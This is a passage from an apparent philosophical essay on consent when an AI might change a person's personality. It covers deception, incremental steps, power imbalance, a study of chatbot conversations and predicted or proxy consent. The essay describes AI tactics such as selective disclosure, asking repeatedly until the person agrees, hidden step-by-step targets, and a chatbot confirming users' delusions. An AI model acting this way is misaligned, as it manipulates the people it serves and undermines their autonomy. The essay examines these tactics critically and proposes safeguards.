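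Suppose a patient refuses any drug with sexual side effects, and his doctor lies to him that a blood-pressure drug has none. Taylor thinks the patient's autonomy suffers because the doctor is now directing his decision. If she had sincerely believed what she said, he would have had the same false belief but would still have directed his own decision. In a third version, the doctor gives him someone else's list of side effects, knows that it omits this one, and is too lazy to mention it. She doesn't care whether he takes the drug. Taylor uses this case to argue that knowingly leaving someone ignorant isn't enough to take over his decision.

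The philosopher Sarah Buss has given perhaps the best argument for the opposing view. If you do something only because you mistakenly think it will avoid a certain result, there is an obvious sense in which you haven't authorised yourself to bring about that result. The patient authorised himself to take a drug without sexual side effects, but the drug he took had them.

Both sides want doctors to inform their patients. Taylor thinks consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, so a patient can act autonomously and still fail to consent. The dispute matters more for how an AI should correct defective consent. If the AI honestly overlooked a side effect, it can tell Ben about it and ask again. But if it selected facts to get him to agree, adding more may not help, because it will select those for the same purpose.

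### When the change removes the wish to withdraw

Participants in medical research can leave a trial whenever they like. This protects them because someone who comes to hate a trial will normally want to leave. Suppose Ben agrees to take the sociability drug for a year, on condition that he can stop at any time. By the third month he likes parties and can hardly remember why he hesitated. He is still free to withdraw, but the drug has removed most of his reasons to do so.

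This does no damage if all has gone as Ben hoped, since his original consent covers the result. It matters when something has gone wrong that he would originally have minded. Perhaps he has stopped calling his two old friends and doesn't miss them. He would once have stopped the drug over this, but he no longer minds, so he won't.

A Dutch case shows how far a treatment can affect a patient's ability to decide about it. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted stimulating electrodes deep in his brain, he entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He was behaving chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's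 symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind if the stimulation stayed off, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about, if it was turned on. His doctors considered him competent to decide while it was off, and in that state he chose to have it on. In line with his wishes, he went to a psychiatric ward under a legal commitment order.

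The doctors sensibly asked him after he had lived in both conditions and while he could think clearly. But his choice removed his power to revise it, because nobody would count a change of mind during the mania as competent. To withdraw, he would have needed someone to lower the stimulation and ask again. He was also under pressure when he chose, since a man who can't get out of bed has a strong reason to accept almost anything that lets him walk. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more like himself with the stimulation on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation of the case, not on the patient's testimony.

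Ben's case would be harder in one way, because he is as competent when outgoing as when reserved. The Dutch patient's doctors knew to ask him when he wasn't manic, since mania made him incompetent. If Ben refuses while the device is off and agrees while it is on, we can't use a test of capacity to decide which answer to follow. A better reason to follow his refusal is that the device didn't influence it.

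### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

Even a completely honest AI can't tell Ben everything that matters. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. In her best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. You can collect facts about vampires, and friends who have accepted may recommend it. But you can't know beforehand what it would be like, and if you accept, you will judge the result with a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that you therefore can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each life and comparing how much you would value it.

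Ben has been to plenty of parties, but he has always wanted to go home. If valid consent required him to know what it is like to love company, he could never consent to the change, however much he wanted it.

That requirement seems too strict. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* discusses Ezra, who can't know what sex is like before he first has it, and Miguel, who receives an experimental vaccine in a trial meant to find out what it does. Most people think both can give valid consent. A researcher in medical law writes in a BMJ blog post that the law already deals with profound unpredictability in organ donation, high-risk surgery and refusals of treatment at the end of life, and does not treat it as a barrier to autonomy.

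Ben's ignorance doesn't void his consent, but he needs to know about it. The AI should tell him that it can't convey what being outgoing would be like for him, and that he would judge the result by different standards from the ones he has now. Ben can learn some of what he's missing from other people's reports. Of the 100 shy people in the earlier example, 40 regretted making themselves go out more. Since going out more doesn't make everyone approve of having done it, the approval of the other 60 is some evidence in its favor. Unanimous delight among the users of a device would be weaker evidence, because the device might have caused the delight.

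### Small steps

Consent to a series of changes can also fail when every yes is valid. Suppose people accept any change of up to 5 points in their sociability from its current level and refuse anything larger. An AI could then move Ben from 30 to 100 in 14 steps. Halfway through, at 65, he happily agrees to 70 because he compares it with 65. At 100, he can't bear an evening alone, and he would have refused at once if the AI had offered him that change at the start.

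Each step Ben takes alters the judgment with which he assesses the next, so none of his answers amounts to consent to the whole change. Separate permissions can add up when this doesn't happen. If you agree to lend a friend £5 on twenty occasions, you have agreed to lend £100, since lending £5 doesn't usually make you care less about the next £5.

In ordinary life too, a man may become thoroughly different over thirty years of marriage, through stages he accepted or barely noticed, and few would say this violated his rights. A long series of small changes isn't wrong merely because it is long. If the AI was aiming at 100 from the start, its series of changes is objectionable because it asked Ben only about the next 5 points and didn't tell him the final target. He would certainly have wanted to know it, so disclosure was incomplete at every step.

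This explanation doesn't cover an AI that has no destination in mind, and just keeps offering whatever it expects Ben to accept next. It has no plan to disclose, yet he may still end up at 100. Preventing this requires a limit that stays where it is as he moves. Before the first step, he could say that he doesn't want to go beyond 45 in total, and the AI could then stop at 45 even if he asks for 50 when he gets there. (Whether an earlier decision should bind a changed person in this way is a question about advance consent.)

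### When the AI can produce the answer

*Consent across power differentials* (Ramana Kumar, 2024) raises a more general problem. If you have a great deal of power over someone, you can manipulate any sign that you are respecting their wishes, even without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in each situation she might set up. By choosing the situation, she more or less chooses the child's answer as well. The problem remains even if the stronger party is loving and sincerely wants consent, and malice was not Kumar's main worry.

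An AI could exploit this without lying to Ben. Suppose he has a 10% chance of saying yes on any given evening. If the AI asks on 20 evenings and his answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The AI could raise that chance by asking only when he has been lonely, or by testing different wordings on a model of him. When he agrees, he may still meet every condition in the table.

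Some readers of Kumar's post thought only a smaller difference in power would help. One compared the problem to that of powerful people who sincerely want honest advisers. Flatterers learn to avoid sounding like flatterers, and an AI could likewise learn to produce whatever its designers count as free agreement. Another suggestion was that the stronger party should know less. Parents find it easier not to meddle when they don't know what their children are doing, and an AI with no access to Ben's messages would be worse at predicting which wording will persuade him. It would also be worse at helping him, and might not notice if he was in trouble.

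Others thought an AI could instead correct for the difference in abilities by building the most accurate model of Ben it can, imagining that model with abilities equal to its own, and negotiating with it. A sceptic pointed out that some people are very hard to model, and asked how accurate the model would have to be. Even if the model were accurate, Ben himself would not have agreed to anything, and a version of him with the AI's abilities might not want what he wants.

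One reader argued that an AI may sometimes act without consent, as a babysitter does when she distracts a toddler who is heading for danger. On this view, a superintelligence loyal to its owner should keep him away from dangers too complicated for him to judge, but leave him the decisions that he can understand and wants to make. This is plausible for some dangers, but it gives the AI little justification for changing Ben. The babysitter can keep the toddler safe without changing the toddler's personality, and Ben understands the difference between a quiet life and a busy one.

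Kumar doubted that one round of information and agreement is ever enough. Respecting people also means giving them ways to object later and a chance to notice what they couldn't have anticipated. Kumar's best answer was continuing dialogue within an inclusive community, though Kumar admitted this was incomplete. Dialogue suits most uses of power better than modification, because a modification can remove the objections that later dialogue was meant to bring out.

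### Approval in real conversations with a chatbot

Kumar's post is about a large difference in power, and present chatbots have much less power over their users. Still, there is already some evidence on how closely people's approval matches their autonomy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgments are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values.

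Transcripts rarely show someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that spies were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote a user's romantic messages in full. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and in a check, its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

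To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers applied the same analysis to a separate set of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary.

| What the AI could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it had happened |
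|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above the overall rate | Above the overall rate |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found in the main sample | Above the overall rate | Below the overall rate |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above the overall rate | Below the overall rate |

Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Ben's conversations about his social life would belong in that category.

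Users therefore tended to approve of these conversations at the time, but approved less once they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. A thumbs up is weak evidence that a user's judgment was his own, and even weaker evidence that he authorised a change in himself, since nobody had asked for his permission.

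The results for beliefs are more worrying. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them mostly kept believing them and kept giving good ratings. A person regrets a mistake only if he still has the beliefs or values that would let him recognise it. A modification that works removes some of those, so asking Ben again after a few months could also fail to reveal a mistake.

These findings have important limits. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the study can't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they missed any regret that users felt later but didn't return to express. Two of the four authors work at the company that made the product and supplied the data and tools. Anthropic itself has remarked that analyses published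 by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions.

Claude also didn't steer most of these users. They asked it what to do and whether they were in the right, and it told them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, and a person can defer autonomously. But they also expect small distortions to compound. Someone who acts on values that aren't his own gets into situations that suit those values, and may gradually lose himself, as people sometimes do over decades in a relationship.

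### Safeguards

An AI that serves Ben's family should not ask for his consent. Someone who gains nothing from a yes could explain the proposal, including who wants the change and how far it is meant to go, and then record his answer. If he refuses, the AI should drop the subject until he raises it, which would remove the advantage of asking on 20 evenings. The same independent person should judge his capacity to consent, using one standard whether he agrees or refuses.

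One way to deal with the fading wish to withdraw is to have the change lapse unless Ben renews it. He might take the drug for a month, stop until it has worn off, and only then decide about another month. As in the Dutch case, he would decide with a clear head and some experience of both conditions. This also helps with Paul's problem, because Ben would learn things from a short trial that he couldn't learn from any description. The method is less useful for coaching, because new habits and tastes don't wear off on a schedule. Even with the drug, friendships made in the first month may change what he wants after it has worn off.

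Ben could guard against small steps by setting a total limit, such as the 45 points above, and letting the effects wear off as far as possible before raising that limit. He could also list warning signs in advance, such as losing touch with his two old friends.

Somebody else should watch for those signs. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two Parkinson's patients whose brain stimulation caused hypomania, a milder form of mania. Neither patient noticed the change or complained of side effects, but their families noticed it, and adjusting the stimulation resolved the problem. Ben's family are badly placed to do this because they would welcome most of the changes that he might not notice, so his two old friends would be a better choice.

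Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots check in with users periodically. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and so may miss patterns that build up over time. It hopes to address this by studying individual users over longer periods. Both ideas are reasonable, though if the same AI does the check-in, it can influence the user's answers. Developers also shouldn't treat ratings as consent, however they use them in training.

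When the stronger party can shape almost any answer, it may be better to restrict what that party may propose. Many universities do this through increasingly strict rules on sexual relationships between professors and students. *Problematising consent* (2025) traces these rules to the insight that power makes it hard for a student to say no to her teacher. Such a rule needn't imply that students can't consent. Rees and Ichikawa, in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, accept that predatory relationships of this kind are wrong, but deny that they are always nonconsensual.

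A similar rule could forbid an AI to propose any lasting change that would also remove the person's wish to undo it. Ben, as a competent adult, could still seek such a change elsewhere, with independent advice. But some people who would be glad of the change would miss out because they would never think to ask for it.

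## Predicted, hypothetical, advance and retrospective consent

Instead of asking Ben, an AI could use a *stand-in for consent*. It might cite a remark he made years ago, get his mother to agree for him, or predict that he would say yes. It might also argue that he would agree if he understood himself better, or that he will be glad of the change next year. People accept each of these stand-ins in some ordinary situations.

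| Stand-in | The claim about Ben | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent | He agreed earlier | A patient agrees to surgery before the anaesthetic |
| Proxy consent | Somebody else agreed for him | A son decides for his unconscious father |
| Predicted consent | He would say yes if we asked him now | A wife takes a chip from her husband's plate |
| Hypothetical consent | He would agree if he were conscious, better informed or more rational | A doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient |
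| Retrospective consent | He will approve afterwards | Friends throw a surprise party |

### Agreeing in advance

Advance consent is the closest of these to actual consent, because the person did decide. It works well for surgery, since a patient under anaesthetic has no current opinion that could conflict with the earlier decision. Its main practical weakness is that few people give it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments for and against such predictors, notes that most people never write an advance directive and that existing directives often don't cover what actually happens.

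Advance consent is harder to rely on when the later person disagrees. A Ulysses contract is named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. In such a contract, someone with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode, even if she refuses at the time. Dutch law allows patients to bind themselves like this. The usual defence is that mania takes away her capacity to decide, and that she will soon return to being the person who signed.

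Neither is true of Ben. Suppose he has agreed to become more outgoing, with his total limit of 45 points. If he says "stop" at 38, the AI should stop, because he is a competent adult and it no longer has the permission it needs to go on. (A process that would be dangerous to interrupt might be an exception.) If he reaches 45 and asks for 50, his old limit gives the AI a good reason to decline, since the AI helped to produce the request. So an AI can sometimes rely on a person's earlier refusal when he later asks for more change, but it shouldn't use his earlier consent to continue after he tells it to stop.

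The best-known dispute about advance consent concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She liked peanut-butter sandwiches and painted much the same picture every day. Suppose she had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia, and she now catches pneumonia. Dworkin thought her doctors should respect the document. He argued that people have an interest in pleasant experiences, but also have *critical interests* in their life as a whole going the way they think it should. Margo can no longer form opinions about how her life should go, so her earlier ones still stand.

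Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should attend to Margo as she is now, enjoying her life and no longer caring about the document. When Margo signed it, she couldn't know what dementia would be like for her. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about the overall shape of their lives.

Their disagreement matters less for Ben than for Margo. Dworkin gives Margo's earlier wishes authority because she can't form new ones of the same kind, but the outgoing Ben can. Suppose Ben had written, "If anyone ever makes me outgoing, change me back." If someone then made him outgoing and he refused to be changed back, neither Dworkin's argument nor Dresser's would justify forcing him, so a person can't easily protect himself from a modification by leaving instructions to reverse it.

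### Letting somebody else decide

In medicine, a proxy, or surrogate, decides for a patient who can't. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the proxy tries to make the decision the patient would have made. Under the *best-interests* standard, which applies when nobody knows the patient's wishes, the proxy chooses what would be best for the patient.

Proxies are not very good at substituted judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That seems too harsh if the 68% figure is right,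 although always guessing the most popular answer can also beat a coin toss. In a 2025 Swiss test, even a simple statistical model predicted people's wishes about resuscitation more accurately than their partners did.

A patient who appoints his sister as his proxy gives her a power that was his, so she can have authority even if she guesses his wishes badly. Similarly, if you authorise a friend to bid for you at an auction and she bids foolishly, you still owe the money. These results are therefore less of a reason to replace proxies than they would be if accuracy were the only source of their authority. A relative whom the law chooses because the patient appointed nobody has a weaker claim to that authority.

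Ben's mother has no such claim, because he can decide for himself and hasn't appointed her. Even if he lost capacity, she would be a poor choice for this decision, because she already wants him to be outgoing.

### Predicting the answer

An AI that knows Ben well might predict what he would want better than his mother could. The idea of using an algorithm instead of a relative's guess is older than current AI systems. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who suggested in 2014 that researchers survey large numbers of people about imagined medical situations. A statistical model could then use facts such as age, religion and education to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

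Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of groups. Two 65-year-old widows from the same town may want different things for different reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a personalised version. It would further train a language model on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts and medical records, so that its predictions reflected the patient's own values.

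Starke and Jox, two critics of the proposal, later helped to build a similar system. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The result is useful, but it concerns a single choice, and 70.6% is close to human surrogates' 68% in the older review. The study also doesn't test the 2024 design, because it used different machine-learning methods. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026)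 that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

They are more encouraged by a study in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that that model was given the interview when it answered, whereas the proposed predictor would have to be trained on years of messages and would probably do worse.

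Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If a patient's messages reveal what he would want, his family and doctors should read them, with their dates and context, because training a model on them loses the difference between a serious remark and a joke. If the messages don't reveal what he would want, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in his style, but the answer will be based on patterns from other people. Marchegiani would rather have an AI find the relevant passages and quote them. This seems better when such passages exist, but the dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of hundreds of small hints that would each mean little to a relative.

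Predictions are also difficult to check. An unconscious patient can't confirm one, and he may die before he can. If he recovers, his illness may have changed his mind. Earp and colleagues suggest asking competent people about imagined situations and comparing their answers with the predictions, which is how researchers already test human surrogates. But preferences also change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

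All these problems would be easier to accept if there were no alternative, as with a patient in a coma, but Ben is awake. The best use of a predictor for him might be one that Ballantyne and Style suggested for advance directives, in which the AI drafts a person's answers and the person corrects and approves them while they still can. The prediction then only saves Ben typing, and the authority comes from his approval.

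### A predictor that is right 90% of the time

Suppose an AI is considering the same change for 10,000 people. If it asked them, 8,000 would agree and 2,000 would refuse. Instead of asking, it predicts their answers with 90% accuracy in each group.

| | Would agree | Would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI changes them | 7,200 | 200 | 7,400 |
| The AI leaves them alone | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

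The AI changes 7,400 people, including 200 (about 2.7%) who would have said no. It does not change 800 who would have said yes. If the predictor were right only 70% of the time in each group, about the overall accuracy of the best Swiss model, the AI would change 6,200 people, including 600 who would have said no.

The result also depends on how popular the change is. Suppose only 2,000 would agree and 8,000 would refuse. With the 90% predictor, the AI would change 1,800 willing people and 800 unwilling ones, so nearly a third of those it changed would have refused. An AI that predicted "no" for everybody would be right only 80% of the time but would wrong nobody, because it would change nobody, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to who bears the errors.

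The 200 may not be a random selection either. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained mainly on other people could make most of its mistakes about these patients. An AI that predicts preferences about personality might be wrong mostly about people who post little online, because it has less of their writing to learn from.

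Requiring more certainty before changing anyone would reduce the 200 but increase the 800. Doctors treating unconscious patients have to accept some such trade-off, but an AI considering whether to make people outgoing can avoid it by sending 10,000 messages to ask them.

### If the predictor were never wrong

With a perfect predictor, the AI would change exactly the 8,000 people who would agree and leave the other 2,000 alone, so nobody would undergo a change they would have refused. Asking them could then seem like a formality.

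Enoch mentions an example from Japa Pallikkathayil that suggests otherwise. Your colleague is away, and you want to borrow a book from his office. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. A perfect prediction of his answer doesn't settle whether you may take the book, because he cares about being asked. Ben could easily feel the same about changes to his temperament.

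Suppose the predictor also checked whether each person minded not being asked, and Ben didn't mind. If the decision is his, something would still be missing, because he wouldn't have made it. Enoch compares consent with winning a race. You don't get the medal just because you would have won under other conditions. Similarly, someone has to give permission. On Feinberg's view, Ben is sovereign over himself, and even a perfect prediction of how he would use that authority doesn't mean he has used it.

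Asking Ben also lets him do more than say yes or no. He might agree to the coaching on condition that his sister stops mentioning it, propose a smaller change, or ask for a month to think. He would know what he had agreed to, and could complain if the AI did something else. To capture all of this, a predictor would have to simulate a conversation in which Ben's replies depended on what the AI said. As we saw when the AI asked him on 20 evenings, there may be no single answer he would give. If the AI chooses which simulated conversation counts, it regains much of the power that consent was supposed to limit.

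People who think consent matters only because it prevents unwelcome results could accept a perfect predictor in place of consent, as long as it also predicted whether people would resent not being asked. Those who think consent matters for other reasons too can still use predictions as evidence about welfare. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) want to use preference predictors to improve best-interests decisions, which doesn't require treating a prediction as permission.

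Ben could also tell the AI, "Accept any invitation you're sure I'd accept." The AI would then have his actual consent to act on its predictions. This is reasonable for invitations, because he can cancel after the AI accepts. Such consent would be much less convincing for lasting changes to his personality, because he wouldn't know which changes he was authorising.

### What someone would agree to under other conditions

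Predicted consent is about what Ben, as he is, would say if asked, while hypothetical consent is about what he would say if something about him were different. The two are hard to separate for an unconscious patient, because we have to imagine her awake to predict her answer.

Enoch considers two objections to hypothetical consent. The first is that it is not consent at all, as with the medal. The second is that it adds nothing to the justification. If an unconscious patient would accept a blood transfusion because she wants to live and see her children, those reasons seem enough to justify giving it, and the fact that she would have agreed merely follows from them.

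He replies to the second objection that her particular reasons may not matter. She might have agreed out of love for her family, fear of death or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may give her the blood in each of these cases, but not in cases where she would have refused, then the fact that she would have agreed explains the pattern better than any one of her reasons does.

To show when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is afraid of needles and regards the fear as a nuisance. The other is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids the transfusion and is central to her life. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the first patient, but that treating the second is more troubling because it goes against something she identifies with. Both would refuse, so their hypothetical refusals can't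 explain the difference. Enoch therefore thinks hypothetical consent matters when the imagined conditions bring out a person's deep commitments and filter out attitudes the person would rather not have.

Even if Ben regards his reserve as a nuisance, like the fear of needles, his hypothetical consent would show only that the change fits his deep commitments, which wouldn't answer the concern about sovereignty. Enoch's example is a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest values, but if he insists, the decision is his. She can't justify refusing by saying that he would decide differently if he thought harder. With an unconscious patient, there is no such decision to override, so hypothetical consent can justify more in that case than in Ben's.

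Someone who relies on hypothetical consent also has to choose the conditions, and this can settle the answer in advance. "Ben would agree if he knew how much he enjoyed the last fourteen parties" is modest, and the AI can test it by telling him. "Ben would agree if he were rational" depends on what counts as rational, and may just mean that there are good reasons to agree. "Ben would agree if he were outgoing" assumes the change that it is meant to justify. (*Coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, faces the same choice of conditions.)

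### Approval that the change produced

Retrospective consent appeals to what Ben will say afterwards. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, tests this with a story about a French clown whose father broke his legs when he was a boy so that he would walk comically. As an old man, the clown was grateful. His father, who had been happy as a clown himself, might have predicted this. Hardly anyone thinks the prediction would have justified breaking the boy's legs.

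The clown's gratitude may be unreasonable, like that of someone whose drug makes him delighted with terrible choices. Harman (2009) uses such a drug in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* to show that later gladness can be worthless, but she argues that there is a puzzle even when the gladness is perfectly reasonable. Suppose the parents of a deaf baby decide against a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear speech. He may grow up with deaf friends and a life he values, and sensibly not wish to have been someone very different. If they choose the implant, he may be just as glad of that. "He'll be glad we did it" would then support either choice, though the parents can make only one.

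Ben's later approval could be reasonable in this way. He might have grown fond of a dozen people he would never otherwise have met, and not want to wish them out of his life. But it doesn't follow that the AI was right to change him.

Howard proposes that later attitudes can help to justify a decision only if we consider those in all the relevant possible futures. We can compare three cases:

| Case | Later view if someone intervenes | Later view if nobody does |
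|---|---|---|
| Setting a child's broken arm | Glad | Wishes someone had set it |
| Breaking the future clown's legs | Glad | Glad to have whole legs |
| Making Ben outgoing | Glad | Glad to be left alone |

This comparison supports treatment only for the broken arm, because both versions of the child favour being treated. In the other cases, each version approves of whatever happened to him.

Retrospective approval is weaker evidence of benefit when an AI can produce the approval directly. Suppose half of all personality changes benefit people and half harm them, and a device leaves 95% of its users glad in either case. If Ben uses the device and is glad, the chance that he benefited is still 50%. If harmful changes left only 40% of users glad, his gladness would raise that chance to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.2), or about 70%. Approval is evidence of benefit only if it is less likely after a harmful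 change, so approval that the modification guarantees is not evidence.

Some later endorsements might still count. Ben might have wished for years, before the AI influenced him, that he found company easier. He might approve after the drug has worn off, or judge the result by something the drug didn't affect, such as whether he has been a better brother. It would also help if he learned exactly what the AI did, including the stories it left out, and still approved, provided the AI hadn't also made him more relaxed about such things. All of this would be good evidence that the change suited him.

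A prediction that someone will be glad of a change doesn't amount to permission to make it. Enoch points out that his Christian Scientist might be quite happy afterwards to have had the transfusion, yet treating her would have been more troubling than treating the man who fears needles. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes the standard view that adults have a "right to be wrong", so a doctor should respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if she knows for certain that the patient will regret it. If the certainty of regret doesn't override a refusal, the certainty that the person would later be glad of the change shouldn't override it either.

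### Emergencies

When a patient arrives unconscious and will die without blood, waiting for her consent is in effect a decision not to treat her. Doctors treat her unless they know she would have refused, because they have strong reason to think she wants to live and cannot ask her in time.

This justification covers only what can't wait. A surgeon repairing an unconscious man's artery may not also straighten his nose, even if she is sure he would like it. If Ben collapses, the AI should call an ambulance and may tell the doctors about his allergies. It may not use the operation to have a sociability device fitted, because waiting until he wakes up would do no harm.

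A brain injury could make this less clear. Suppose a stroke leaves Ben confused and unusually talkative, and a treatment would probably clear the confusion and bring back his reserve. His family may prefer him talkative, but while he can't decide, the best guide is the values he had before the stroke, and he liked being quiet. If he later regains capacity and wants to stay talkative, his present wishes should take priority.

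### Children

Parents often deliberately change their children's traits. They teach a shy child to say hello and an aggressive one not to bite. People generally don't expect parents to get the child's consent, and a ban on shaping children would prevent them from becoming adults who could consent.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that children have some rights *in trust*. A child can't yet choose a career, a religion or whether to have children, but adults can violate her right to choose later by closing off those options now. This explains what the clown's father did wrong without relying on what his son would come to think, because breaking a boy's legs removes many lives he might have chosen.

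Feinberg's idea doesn't require parents to maximise the number of options, which would be hard because the same choice can add some options and remove others. Ten years of serious violin practice does both, and so does a cochlear implant. An implant gives a deaf child better access to the hearing world, but may reduce the child's access to sign language and Deaf culture. Howard notes that implants are generally thought to work best before the age of three, so waiting until the child can decide may also limit the child's options.

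Older children have views of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old with a failing heart who refused a transplant and said she wouldn't change her mind. In the real British case behind the example, the girl did change her mind, had the operation and was glad of it at 18. A tool's correct prediction of this would not necessarily have justified overruling her, because the freedom to refuse may have given her room to reconsider, and forced treatment might have hardened her opposition. The evidence is also incomplete, because children who die after refusing can't say later whether they approve.

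Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish between what Hannah's adult self would choose if she could travel back in time and what she would be glad had happened. Researchers can usually collect evidence only about what people are glad had happened, and a treatment can influence that. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predictions of a child's future preferences can't support substituted judgment, as predictions might for an adult who once had settled values, but may help show what is in the child's interests. They think the case for using predictions is strongest for children who can't yet decide but will be able to later.

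Suppose parents ask an AI to make their quiet eight-year-old outgoing. Helping her speak up in class would give her a new choice and still let her spend her evenings reading, but removing her liking for solitude would take a choice away. The AI could predict with some confidence that she would approve of the change at 18, but if it talks to her every day for ten years, her approval will be partly a result of its influence.

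### People who do not exist yet

An embryo has no wishes for parents to consider when they alter its genes, but Jürgen Habermas thought they could sometimes appeal to the consent of the future person. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003 in English), he argued that parents may use genetic treatment to prevent severe disease, because we can presume that the person would agree to avoid something almost everyone regards as terrible. They may not use it to give a child talents or a temperament they like. In his view, such a child might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, since another person's intentions would be built into her from the start and she couldn't contest them as she could her upbringing.

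Savulescu, one of Wilkinson's co-authors, denies that the line between therapy and enhancement matters in this way. He thinks disease is bad because it makes lives go worse, and other traits can do that too. In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), he argued that couples who can choose between possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Selecting a different embryo doesn't modify anybody, because a different child is born. But his reasoning about well-being also applies to altering an embryo that will be born anyway. If an outgoing temperament made lives go better, he would have a reason to favour it, whereas Habermas would object to imposing it.

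Habermas seems right that people can usually resist their upbringing more easily than their genes, but the difference is less sharp than his argument requires. A child can't argue with a parent who shaped her before she could speak, and an adult can sometimes resist a genetic tendency. His distinction between therapy and enhancement is also hard to apply in some cases, such as changing a gene that makes severe shyness more likely.

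His appeal to presumed consent is weaker still. On Enoch's account, hypothetical consent matters because it reflects commitments a person already has, and an embryo has none. Saying that the future child would agree to avoid a terrible disease amounts to saying that avoiding it is good for nearly anyone. That may well justify the treatment, but on grounds of welfare rather than consent. This reasoning doesn't support choosing a temperament on the grounds that the child will be glad of it, because she would judge that choice with the temperament her parents chose.

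## Preferences about what other people should be like

An AI that looks for a stand-in for Ben's consent at least treats the decision as his, while one that simply adds up everybody's preferences treats him as one person among many. Suppose 99 of Ben's neighbors want him to be outgoing and would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction if he were, but Ben would lose 40. The total is 99 − 40 = +59, so this AI would change him.

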